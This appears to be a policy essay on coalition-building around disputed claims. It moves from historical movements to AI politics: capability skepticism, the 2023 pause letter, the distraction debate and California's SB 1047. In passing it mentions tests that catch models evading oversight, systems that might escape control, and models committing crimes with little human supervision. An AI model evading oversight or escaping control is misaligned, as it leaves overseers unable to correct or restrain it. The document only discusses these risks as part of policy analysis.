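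A disagreement that partners agreed to ignore can also become important later. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, once campaigned with the National Organization for Women for equal rights and against domestic violence. After *Roe v. Wade* (1973) made abortion a central issue for feminists, the group struggled to find partners. Outside events can also remove the reason for an alliance. One American anti-war coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leadership as the problem.

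There is much less evidence on what coalitions win, as Van Dyke and Amos acknowledge. Broad coalitions did better in several comparisons of Latin American campaigns, but this may be because popular causes attract more partners and are also more likely to win.

Cress and Snow (2000) made one of the few systematic attempts to explain what movements achieve. They studied 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities and looked for combinations of conditions that led to four types of gain. They recorded whether each group was viable, used disruptive tactics, had sympathetic allies, faced a supportive city government, and had a clear account of the problem and of the solution (data reproduced in QCApro's *Outcomes of Homeless Social Movement Organizations*). Benford and Snow report that six combinations led to success. Clear accounts appeared in these combinations more often than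 any other condition, and no other condition appeared in more than three.

This suggests that a group should know what is wrong and what it wants. It doesn't show that the reason should be uncontroversial, since a disputed claim can be clear. The study's six yes-or-no conditions allow 64 combinations, so its 15 cases leave most of them unobserved. Well-run groups may also simply be better at both explaining themselves and winning. Benford (1997) had complained that research on framing lacked systematic empirical studies, and one study of this size could do little to change that.

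### Prohibition without a shared reason

The Anti-Saloon League helped win a national ban on alcohol by focusing on how politicians voted, with little regard for why. Its older rival, the Prohibition Party, asked voters to leave their own party and accept a platform that included other reforms. The League, which began in Ohio in 1893, backed any Republican or Democrat who would vote "dry", including those who drank. In 1905 it campaigned against Myron Herrick, Ohio's Republican governor, and politicians in both parties noticed when he lost while other Republicans on the statewide ticket won.

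Daniel Okrent's history of Prohibition, *Last Call* (2010), describes the varied groups that supported the ban. Many Protestants considered drinking a sin, and suffragists blamed it for violence and poverty at home. Some employers wanted sober workers, some radicals thought drink kept workers docile, and the Ku Klux Klan associated it with Catholics and immigrants. Few of these groups could have agreed on why alcohol should be banned, and the Anti-Saloon League, which led the campaign, did not require them to.

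Congress approved the Eighteenth Amendment in 1917, and enough states had ratified it by January 1919. The League's method only partly explains this. The federal income tax, introduced in 1913, made the government less dependent on taxes from alcohol. War with Germany then damaged the reputation of the brewers, many of whom were German-American. The League could also raise money and reach voters through thousands of churches, an advantage that no AI campaign has.

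The coalition had agreed on a ban but not on what it covered. The amendment prohibited "intoxicating liquors" but did not define them. Later in 1919, Congress set the limit at 0.5% alcohol, banning the beer and light wine that some supporters had expected to keep. Enforcement was difficult, the Depression made the lost jobs and tax revenue harder to defend, and the country repealed the amendment in 1933.

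### From moral objections to wrongful convictions

For decades, American opponents of the death penalty argued mainly that the state should not kill, and most of the public disagreed. In 1994, 80% of Americans told Gallup that they supported executing murderers. During the 1990s, lawyers, journalists and students drew attention to the fact that courts were sentencing innocent people to death, which DNA tests could sometimes prove. People who believe that murderers deserve to die can also find wrongful death sentences intolerable.

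In *The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence* (2008), Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun examined nearly 4,000 *New York Times* articles about capital punishment from 1960 onwards and recorded the arguments in each. Innocence had long been a minor theme, but it became prominent at the end of the 1990s, and the tone of coverage turned against the death penalty. New death sentences fell from around 300 a year in the mid-1990s to fewer than 150 by 2005. In their statistical model, the tone of coverage helped predict the number of death sentences even after controlling for homicides and public opinion.

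The timing fits, but other things changed too. Murder rates fell, more states let juries choose life imprisonment without parole, and defence lawyers improved. The exonerations may also have influenced prosecutors and jurors directly, regardless of news coverage. Illinois provides more persuasive evidence. Governor George Ryan, a Republican who had supported the death penalty, suspended executions in January 2000, after the state had exonerated 13 people on death row and executed 12. Ryan cited the risk of killing an innocent person. Illinois abolished the death penalty in 2011.

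The innocence argument also depends on a factual claim, but people could check it one case at a time, and each exoneration made it harder to deny. Its weakness is that it supports reform as well as abolition. Someone who worries only about mistakes may be satisfied with DNA testing and better lawyers, and has no reason to oppose executing a prisoner who is plainly guilty. Part of the movement already had narrower aims. Benford and Snow cite Haines, who found the movement divided between abolitionists and lawyers trying to save individual clients.

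### Conservatives against long sentences

Liberals had argued for years that American prisons held too many people and treated black Americans unjustly, but many Republican politicians saw this as soft on crime. *Prison Break* (2016), by David Dagan and Steven Teles, traces how some conservatives came to support similar policies based on their own principles. These conservatives described prisons as an expensive government programme with poor results. Evangelicals such as Chuck Colson, a former aide to President Nixon who had served time in prison, spoke of redemption.

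Texas became the best-known example of bipartisan prison reform. In 2007 officials predicted that the state would need about 17,000 more prison beds within five years. Jerry Madden, a Republican, and John Whitmire, a Democrat, persuaded the legislature to spend $241 million on treatment and alternatives to prison instead. In 2010 a conservative Texas think tank started a national campaign called Right on Crime, and Newt Gingrich signed its statement of principles. In 2018 the U.S. Senate voted 87 to 12 for the First Step Act, which shortened some federal sentences.

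Dagan and Teles put at least as much weight on the messengers as on the message. Conservatives with solid reputations vouched for reform, which showed other conservatives that they could support it without changing sides. These were the "surprising validators" that Bristow and colleagues hope to preserve in the AI debate. The evidence comes largely from interviews and case histories, which can help show how people changed their minds but can't show what would have happened without their support. Reform had also become less risky for politicians because crime had been falling since the early 1990s, and the 2008 recession made prison budgets harder to defend.

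The new arguments also favoured more modest reforms. Reformers agreed most easily on shorter sentences for people convicted of drug and property offences, but more than half of the people in state prisons were there for violent crimes. When a state has money to spare, concern about cost gives it little reason to shorten their sentences.

### Peak oil and a forecast that failed

Peak oil campaigners tied their demands to a forecast with a date. In 1998 Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, two veterans of the oil industry, wrote in *Scientific American* that world production of conventional oil would probably begin to decline within ten years. Their forecast had a precedent in the geologist M. King Hubbert's correct 1956 prediction that American production would peak by about 1970. Campaigners concluded that governments needed emergency programmes for other fuels and that towns should prepare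 to produce more of their own food and energy.

Oil prices rose steeply until 2008, which made the forecast seem right. In 2005 Matthew Simmons, an investment banker who believed the forecast, bet the journalist John Tierney $5,000 that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010. The average was less than half that. Meanwhile, companies had learned to extract oil from shale at a profit, and American production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 12 million in 2019. The Oil Drum, the best-known website on the subject, stopped publishing new articles in 2013.

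The forecasters were partly right. In 2010 the International Energy Agency judged that production of conventional crude oil had peaked in 2006. But people had supported emergency measures because they expected a shortage of oil, and a peak in one category of oil was not an emergency. Many of the measures would still have reduced pollution and dependence on imports, but a campaign that had spent years warning of shortage could not easily make that argument.

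The Transition Towns movement, which started in Totnes, England, in 2006, was in a better position because it had given climate change as a second reason for using less oil. It continued after fears of an oil shortage faded. This one case doesn't prove that the climate argument kept it going, and local friendships may have helped as much.

A new reason does not guarantee that a movement will grow, either. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, a survey of American peace organisations in 1988 and 1992, found that they had moved away from frames such as the nuclear freeze as the Cold War ended, but the movement still shrank.

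### Adding policies instead of reasons

Advocates of the Green New Deal tried to enlarge the coalition for climate policy by combining it with jobs, housing and health care. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) tested this idea with a conjoint experiment on a representative sample of 2,476 Americans. In the main experiment, each person chose between two climate packages three times. The contents of the packages varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how each item affected people's choices.

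| Change to the package | Effect on support, in percentage points | Effect among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Add a job guarantee | +12 | No clear fall |
| Add affordable housing | +11 | No clear change |
| Add unionised clean-energy jobs | +10 | No clear fall |
| Add a $15 minimum wage | +9 | No clear change |
| Add free college tuition | +8 | Fall |
| Add government health insurance | +7 | Fall |
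| Add retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 | No clear fall |
| Raise monthly household energy costs by $35, not $10 | −12 | Fall |
| Raise monthly household energy costs by $55, not $10 | −21 | Fall |

This only appears to contradict the advice to keep a demand separate from other disputed matters. People can want a job guarantee whatever they believe about the climate, and they can weigh it against a cost they dislike. In the table, affordable housing almost makes up for an extra $25 on the monthly energy bill. A disputed claim offers no such compensation, so a legislator who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy gets nothing in return for their vote by hearing more about it.

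Policies also differ from arguments because they apply to everyone once they become law. Advocates can give farmers one reason for a bill and consumers another, as the clean food campaigners did, but they can't give the two groups different minimum wages. In practice, a campaign can bundle both policies and arguments. Supporters of the Green New Deal often present climate change and inequality as linked crises, a claim that people may reject, but the participants could choose a package without accepting it. Research on solution aversion suggests that an unwelcome policy may even make people doubt the problem itself.

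Participants had to pick one package from each pair, even if they disliked both, so the percentages show which packages people prefer, not whether a majority would vote for any of them. Participants also did not hear the attacks that a real bill would face. The experiment gives advocates some reason to try adding retraining or help with electricity bills to an AI audit law, but it does not support adding a forecast of extinction.

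### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson is that how much a coalition must agree on depends on what it demands. People who want to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws need to agree only on a vote, and the clean food campaign and the Anti-Saloon League suggest that they can do so for very different reasons. Writing an audit law requires agreement on details, as Prohibition did when lawmakers had to define "intoxicating". Someone must decide whether auditors will test for loss of control, and partners who avoided the subject will then have to discuss it. They would be wise to settle a few such details before the law passes.

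A campaign that changes the reason for its demand also needs evidence for the new reason. Opponents of the death penalty could point to exonerated prisoners, and Texas reformers had a forecast of prison costs that legislators could check against the budget. Advocates of AI rules have comparable evidence for fraud and faulty products. They have less for a permanent loss of human control, because the event would come too late to help the campaign, though tests that catch models evading oversight can provide some. An audit campaign that focuses only on fraud could gain allies but fail to achieve its main goal, as the Ogoni did.

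Earlier movements had more time to build trust, which is an important difference from AI policy. The League worked for a quarter of a century before the amendment passed, and the innocence argument took years of casework. AI models change within months, which also means that forecasts are tested sooner. Capability skeptics currently look most like peak oil proponents, since both predicted limits that engineers then passed. Anyone who predicts superintelligence by a particular year runs a similar risk of being proved wrong.

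The histories of earlier movements probably make backing away from a disputed claim look safer than it is, because these campaigns are famous for having won something. Nobody has counted the movements that gave up their most alarming claim, lost their most committed members and disappeared.

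## Demands tied to the claim that AI does not really work

Capability skepticism entered AI politics from linguistics. Its best-known phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which appeared 20 months before ChatGPT. Google asked the two authors it employed to withdraw the paper or remove their names, and both had left the company by the time it came out. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The episode helps explain why critics in this tradition distrust what AI companies say about their own products.

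### From stochastic parrots to *The AI Con*

The paper's central argument is that language models learn the forms of language, such as written words, without the meanings paired with them. Developers trained the models to predict words from other words, so the models only ever encountered forms. People who read fluent text assume that somebody meant something by it, because in human conversation somebody nearly always did, so they supply the meaning themselves. Bender and colleagues concluded that a language model was "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without any reference to meaning, and called it a stochastic parrot.

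Most of the recommendations in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" do not depend on its claim that language models do not understand language. The paper recommends that researchers consider environmental impact and financial cost before starting a project, collect no more text than they can document, and imagine in advance how the project might fail. It cites a training procedure that emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Someone who thinks models understand language can still object to those emissions, although they may also think the result justifies them.

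Several of the harms in the paper happen because the models write well. Extremists could use the models to fill recruitment forums with convincing posts. Fluent machine translation can hide mistakes, and the paper describes a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna turned the argument into a general case against the industry. Hanna works at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. Bender and Hanna call AI "a marketing term" that companies use when they profit from making software seem human. They prefer to talk about automation and ask exactly what a company is automating, since a program that sorts photographs has little in common with one that sets bail. This advice is useful to legislators, who might otherwise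 assume that software for screening benefit claims is as capable as the latest chatbot.

Their examples of harm include Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, two black residents of Detroit whom police arrested after facial recognition software wrongly matched their photographs to footage of thefts. Woodruff was eight months pregnant. These cases are good reasons to restrict police use of the software, regardless of what chatbots can do.

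### Why critics tie the claim to policy

Bender and Hanna believe that lawmakers who accept the industry's description of AI will write bad laws. Their book opens with a Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI would destroy humanity, and got answers from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think such numbers make the companies look powerful and distract lawmakers from people like Williams. They argue that lawmakers must discard the framing to make smart policy. This is argument bundling because it makes rejecting the industry's claims a condition of regulating the industry well.

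Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for the wider problem of critics repeating a seller's exaggerated claims as warnings, which helps advertise the product. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. People who warn that Meta has built something like a mind-control ray are repeating what Mark Zuckerberg tells investors about its advertising.

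Repeating companies' claims about how powerful AI is can help advertise their products, but that doesn't make the claims false. A drug company may benefit when critics call its painkiller dangerously strong, even if the critics are right. A campaign can avoid advertising AI by saying nothing about how capable it is, rather than by calling it useless.

The tie visibly affected the response to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. Three days later, Emily Bender and her co-authors on the parrots paper replied in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they said that fearmongering and hype overshadowed these points, and they asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. According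 to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, Bender urged policymakers to ignore the letter. Bender (2023) made the same case in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*.

Two groups wanted watermarks but did not campaign for them together. Different wording might not have helped, because they also had different priorities and little trust in each other.

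### The argument of 2026

In *The left is missing out on AI*, a February 2026 essay in the newsletter Transformer, Kagan-Kans (2026) accused the left of giving up its influence over AI. He quoted four left-leaning magazines that described chatbots as machines for predicting or rearranging text. He argued that this view leaves the left with nothing to demand, because "if AI is fake, nothing needs to be done" except to expose it. He thought the left was neglecting subjects such as universal basic income, treaties to slow a race to superintelligence, and the use of AI to improve public services.

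Kagan-Kans accepted that models work at least partly by predicting the next word, but said one cannot judge from this how much they can do. He drew a comparison with climate change, where carbon dioxide's 0.04% share of the atmosphere sounds too small to matter unless one knows how the gas absorbs infrared radiation. He also thought the left's suspicion was understandable, because technology companies had just spent a decade promoting cryptocurrency and AI executives keep building products that they say might destroy the world.

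Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the Luddites, answered within days in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (Merchant, 2026). He pointed to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, local campaigns that have stopped data centres, popular state laws, public support for Hollywood's striking writers and actors in 2023, and California's No Robo Bosses Act. He suspected that people who call the left ignorant about AI want to change the terms of the debate.

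The two men are partly talking about different debates. Merchant counts fights in workplaces, town councils and state legislatures, while Kagan-Kans is mostly concerned with preparing for far more capable systems. The left could be winning those fights while being almost absent from the debate about how to prepare.

Merchant's list also overstates the left's success. He concedes that AI executives themselves did much to frighten the public. Opposition to data centres is not especially left-wing. TechYes cites a count by the research group Data Center Watch in which 55% of the politicians who publicly opposed large projects were Republicans. The No Robo Bosses Act would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it was too broad.

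Bracy mostly sided with the left's critics, although she found Merchant's reply persuasive. She runs TechEquity, which leads a California coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights, consumer and privacy groups. She thinks it doesn't matter politically whether general AI is near, because the technology is already changing society. Her coalition's programme assumes that AI will have profound effects. She thinks the left has gained ground largely because the industry behaves so badly, and that the left struggles to talk about what AI does to children, relationships and the dignity of work. The most compelling argument for regulation she had heard came from Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist.

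Saying that capability doesn't matter is consistent with saying that dismissing AI is a liability. A campaign can leave open whether machines will soon match humans at everything, but it can't easily tell a mother whose child died after talking to a chatbot that chatbots are inconsequential. Bracy met one such mother at a conference in New Orleans.

Gita Jackson's Aftermath reply to Kagan-Kans, *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, makes two arguments. Jackson first defends the parrots view, partly by saying that chatbots often miscount the letters in "strawberry", a test that leading models now pass routinely. Jackson then asks who benefits from AI and whether it improves workers' lives, questions that do not depend on the parrots view.

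Some on the left agree that the left lacks a programme, but for reasons other than skepticism about AI. In *Missing from the Future*, jodi7768 complains that local campaigns against data centres offer only arguments about the environment and the cost of living.

### Which demands need the claim

Most of the demands that skeptics make do not require anyone to be a skeptic:

| Demand | What supporters need to believe | What happens if AI improves |
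|---|---|---|
| Penalties for false advertising | A particular product does less than its seller promises | Cases against that product get weaker |
| Letting the investment bubble burst | AI will stop improving or never pay for itself | The reason disappears |
| Human review of automated firing | Employers let software make such decisions | The demand survives |
| Consent and payment for training data | Companies copied protected work | The demand survives, and lost sales may be easier to show |
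| Liability for false or harmful output | The product sometimes causes harm | The demand survives, perhaps with fewer cases |
| Union control over AI at work | Employers may use AI against staff | The demand becomes more urgent |

To bring a false advertising case, a regulator has to argue that one product falls short of its claims, but does not need to take a view on AI as a whole. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing on general text had found it to be 53% accurate.

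Some copyright arguments are stronger if AI works well. In a 2025 case that authors brought against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that AI could harm writers by flooding the market with competing books. He ruled for Meta because these authors had offered too little evidence of this harm. Novelists who tell a court that AI writing is worthless will have trouble proving that readers buy it instead of their books.

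Liability requires only that a product sometimes goes wrong. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, an interview with Hayes, Merchant said that a German court had found Google liable for false information and that Google's AI summaries were wrong about 10% of the time. The issue would remain even if accuracy improved a great deal. If Google produced a billion summaries a day and one in a thousand was false, it would publish a million false ones a day.

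A union can make demands about AI without taking a position on whether it works, as the Writers Guild of America did in the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. After 148 days, it won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and makes them tell writers when material they provide was generated by it. Writers could support these terms whether they thought AI scripts would always be terrible or feared they would soon be good. The wording of the AI demand explains only a little of the victory, because the strike was also about streaming pay and the size of writing staffs, and the actors walked out too.

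Many of Bender and Hanna's demands don't depend on their view of AI, so even a legislator who expects superintelligence next year could vote for them. GeekWire reports that they want transparency, disclosure, accountability, quick ways to correct automated decisions, and strong data protection. In *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview by Hendrix (2025), Hanna praised union contracts at media companies and gig workers' use of privacy law, and Bender called labour protections "a really important kind of AI regulation".

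### Useless technology and lost jobs

Skeptics often say both that AI can't do people's jobs and that employers will replace workers with it. Kagan-Kans found this baffling. Both claims can be true if employers are making a mistake, and Doctorow thinks they are. He predicts that companies will fire productive workers, replace them with "janky AI", and then find that the AI is gone and they can't rehire the workers. But mistakes cost employers money, so the problem should at least partly correct itself. Interviewer Jon Bateman put a similar point to Merchant in *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026).

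Merchant answered that, throughout the history of automation, what managers can do with a machine has mattered more than how powerful it is. In the early nineteenth century, English stocking makers knitted each stocking in one piece. The wide frame let less skilled workers make cloth quickly and stitch it into stockings, which fell apart sooner at the seam. But these stockings were cheaper, so factory owners still drove skilled workers out of business.

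He sees the same pattern among the hundreds of workers he has heard from. Illustrators and copywriters have lost work on internal presentations, where companies no longer need very good pictures. Employers ask translators to correct AI drafts and then pay them less because the task seems to need less skill. Managers can also use the threat of replacement to discourage people from asking for a raise or joining a union.

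In *Does AI Work?*, Blix borrows from psychology the idea that people can usually do a task faster if they accept more errors. Whether a tool "works" therefore depends on how many errors someone will tolerate. Suppose a translation agency pays a skilled translator $300 a day for ten documents, and 2% of the documents contain a serious error. With AI drafts and a less skilled editor, it pays $200 a day for 30 documents, and 6% contain a serious error. The new method triples the share of documents with a serious error but cuts the cost per document from $30 to about $7. The agency saves money by switching unless each serious error costs it more than about $580.

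If customers bear the consequences of errors, the agency has little reason to keep the translator. A law that made the agency pay $1,000 for each serious error would lead it to keep her. But if the AI method later became as accurate as the translator, the agency would switch anyway, and only a demand about jobs or bargaining power could protect her.

In April, *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026) reported the headline finding that AI's work was mostly "minimally sufficient". Work of that quality is what threatens the illustrators in Merchant's account, though skeptics can also take the finding as support for their view.

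Merchant's argument still requires AI to be fairly capable. Employees won't be intimidated by a machine that obviously can't do anything, and an agency can't sell translations that nobody understands. He told Bateman that he would "definitely not go so far" as to say AI isn't useful, and he accepted that it can write code. The most durable version of the labour argument therefore no longer relies on the claim that AI is useless.

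Bender and Hanna take the middle position that AI won't take your job but will make it worse. In support, Hanna cited a Danish study of about 25,000 workers, which she said had found no real increase in productivity. That study covered the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. The claim that AI will make jobs worse is easier to defend, because employers can make jobs worse with many kinds of software, while the claim that it won't take jobs is a forecast about what AI will never do.

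### Skeptics in the safety debate

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, artist and researcher Salvaggio (2025) makes the best case for keeping skeptics involved even as AI improves. Salvaggio argues that one of the biggest dangers is misplaced trust. Officials who hear that superhuman AI is six to ten years away may assume that today's systems are ready for jobs they can't do reliably. When a system fails, talk of "deceptive machines" can make it seem more impressive and hide the decisions of the company that built it.

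Salvaggio also objects to neutral words such as "safety" and "responsibility". They help believers and skeptics work together, but people who consider general AI inevitable developed much of this vocabulary. Skeptics at policy meetings apologise for sounding skeptical, and anyone who brings up corporate power seems to be introducing politics into an engineering discussion. This is a serious objection to unbundled arguments, because if partners agree not to discuss what AI can do, the better-organised side may settle the question through the terms everyone uses.

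The warning about trust can hold however capable AI is, because people can trust any system more than they should. A clerk will probably check the work of a program that is wrong one time in five but may stop checking one that is wrong one time in 500. Salvaggio's other claims are less convincing now, including the suggestion that apparent improvements often come from better presentation rather than better reasoning.

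### What happened to the claim by late 2026

The literary magazine n+1 wrote in autumn 2025 that AI's improvement was "already slowing" and would stall, and that the bubble would burst. Kagan-Kans notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released three much stronger models within weeks. By December 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Models still made mistakes, but a campaign could no longer credibly tell the public that they were useless or had stopped improving.

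Bender holds that training on form alone can't "in principle" teach a model meaning, so no test result could disprove her argument. That makes the argument a poor guide to policy. A legislator deciding whether to allow AI in a hospital needs to know how often the system misses a tumour, and it may miss very few without understanding anything.

Demands that relied on AI's failure became much less persuasive. Investors could still lose a lot of money, and a crash would probably cancel some data centres, but the existing models would continue to work. A legislator who waits for a crash also has nothing to vote for. Other demands need only a small change. Someone who wants to keep AI out of decisions about disability benefits because it is unreliable could ask for a ban until independent tests show an acceptable error rate. Skeptics and enthusiasts could both support that rule, since each side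 would expect the test results to support its view.

### What happened to the coalition

There is much less evidence that the left lost allies because of capability skepticism. Kagan-Kans relies mainly on quotations from magazines and social media, which show what some writers believe but not whether anyone joined or left a campaign because of it. He also cites a survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants used AI daily for work, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. The gap may reflect skepticism, but it could also reflect different clients or objections to how companies train their models.

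Bracy knows more about how a coalition works, and she says that dismissive views are widespread among her colleagues. But her own coalition doesn't rely on those views, so we can't tell from its progress how much they would have hurt it. At the New Orleans conference, where participants wrote the Pro-Human AI Declaration, 97% of the people were new to her. Dismissiveness may have kept the left away from religious leaders and bereaved parents, or the groups may simply have had few occasions to meet.

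The Nation cites a February 2026 survey in which 63% of Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs. A skeptics' campaign that begins by calling AI a fraud may not appeal to them, though they might still join if they liked its demand. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* describes polls in which people favour using AI but don't want data centers nearby.

Parts of the left have also moved away from the claim that AI does not really work, without any obvious split. The Nation, one of the four magazines that Kagan-Kans criticised, had compared a chatbot's knowledge to a calculator's. It now backs Senator Bernie Sanders, who warns that AI is advancing quickly and that Congress pays it too little attention.

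Skepticism may also have attracted supporters. On the day in May 2025 when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Hanna told Hendrix that educating policymakers had been "really awful" but educating the public had been "very fruitful". Readers kept saying that the book put into words what they already felt, but people who write to an author usually agree with the author. Given its vote, the House would probably have resisted Hanna's demands however she argued for them.

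## Demands tied to forecasts of catastrophe, and California's two frontier AI bills

Two public statements in 2023 brought the fear of an AI catastrophe into ordinary politics. The first, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories did not quickly stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It supported this demand with questions about propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace people and the loss of control of civilisation. Not all of these concerns are arguments for a pause. The propaganda of 2023 came from models already on sale, so a halt to training larger ones would have done nothing about it.

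Further down, the letter made other demands, including new regulators, watermarks, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Someone who found predictions of extinction absurd could have supported nearly all of them, but the pause got most of the attention.

The letter's first footnote cited the stochastic parrots paper as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" is dangerous, but the paper makes no such claim about intelligence. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Gebru and colleagues said in their joint reply that calling models "minds" shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. They wanted gig workers, artists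 and the people who filter violent material out of chatbots to have a say in what companies build.

The second statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out that May and contained no specific demand. Its single sentence describes reducing the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. People can sign a statement like this without endorsing a policy they might dislike, but signing also commits them to very little. Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed the first serious attempt by an American state to pass a law based on the claim.

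### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics of both statements argued that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this argument from articles and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

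1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The remaining premise is that, if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms of today's AI. Swoboda and colleagues think most of this is unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so their reasoning deserves a careful check.

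Swoboda and colleagues argue that ChatGPT explains the investment more simply. On their account, funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, because people had seen a product that worked, and the same product alarmed people. This is plausible for 2023 but less so for earlier years. Landau-Taylor (2025), in the Palladium essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, points out that DeepMind's founder met his first investor, Peter Thiel, at an event held by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed a letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and co-founded OpenAI months later. Warnings about superintelligence therefore helped DeepMind find money and inspired OpenAI. Landau-Taylor has no sympathy for campaigns against biased algorithms, but his history supports the campaigners' first premise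 better than the press evidence that Swoboda and colleagues found.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that the second premise has cause and effect backwards. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, but they did so by playing down the danger. Money and access are enough to explain their influence.

On the third point, Swoboda and colleagues mention whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks. A company that wanted the public to worry about its technology would be unlikely to do that. But a company could welcome vague talk about the distant future and still suppress specific complaints about its current products.

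The evidence against the fourth premise is better. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. He was vetoing the bill about catastrophe. California's legislature had clearly been able to work on both deepfakes and mass casualties in the same session. It might have passed more bills on present harms if SB 1047 had not taken up so much time, but nobody has shown that it would have.

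Even if all four effects are real, they distract from present harms only if attention is limited, so that more for catastrophe leaves less for those harms. Public concern doesn't seem to be limited in this way. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that people who read apocalyptic warnings stayed worried about present threats. Money is limited in this way, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the European nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. The distraction argument is stronger for this money than for legislation, though some of the donors might never have funded research on discrimination or working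 conditions.

Müller and Spielkamp also make a more philosophical version of the argument. They define longtermism as the view that the far future should dominate decisions made today. On this view, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs any present harm. They conclude that work on present and future harms could in theory be complementary, but that in practice one framework "is designed to override the other".

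This is a fair objection to that kind of calculation, but people can fear a catastrophe without it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive amounts to 8 million expected deaths, without counting anyone not yet born. Müller and Spielkamp's other objection is harder to answer. The result depends entirely on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which comes from somebody's judgment because no one can observe a thousand worlds and count the extinctions. The same uncertainty applies to an estimate of zero. Legislators can partly avoid the dispute because they don't need to rank the two kinds of harm to vote for two bills in the same week.

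### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations, about ten times as many as any model then in existence. Developers had to write a safety plan before training such a model and be able to shut it down. They could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and from 2026 they had to hire an outside auditor every year. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from crimes by a model acting with little human supervision. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute,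 for researchers and startups.

The bill's findings state that AI could help people create weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks, but they don't mention extinction. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis that staff prepared for legislators that June, opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of human extinction. It also quoted both of the 2023 statements and presented the bill as a way to oversee systems that might escape control. Some of the people recommending the bill thus added a much more disputed claim to its fairly modest premise.

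The same analysis also argued, without relying on extinction, that companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Wiener himself preferred to talk about the present. He told KQED that the bill concerned "harms that people are trying to perpetrate today", such as shutting down the electric grid, and said, "It's not science fiction at all."

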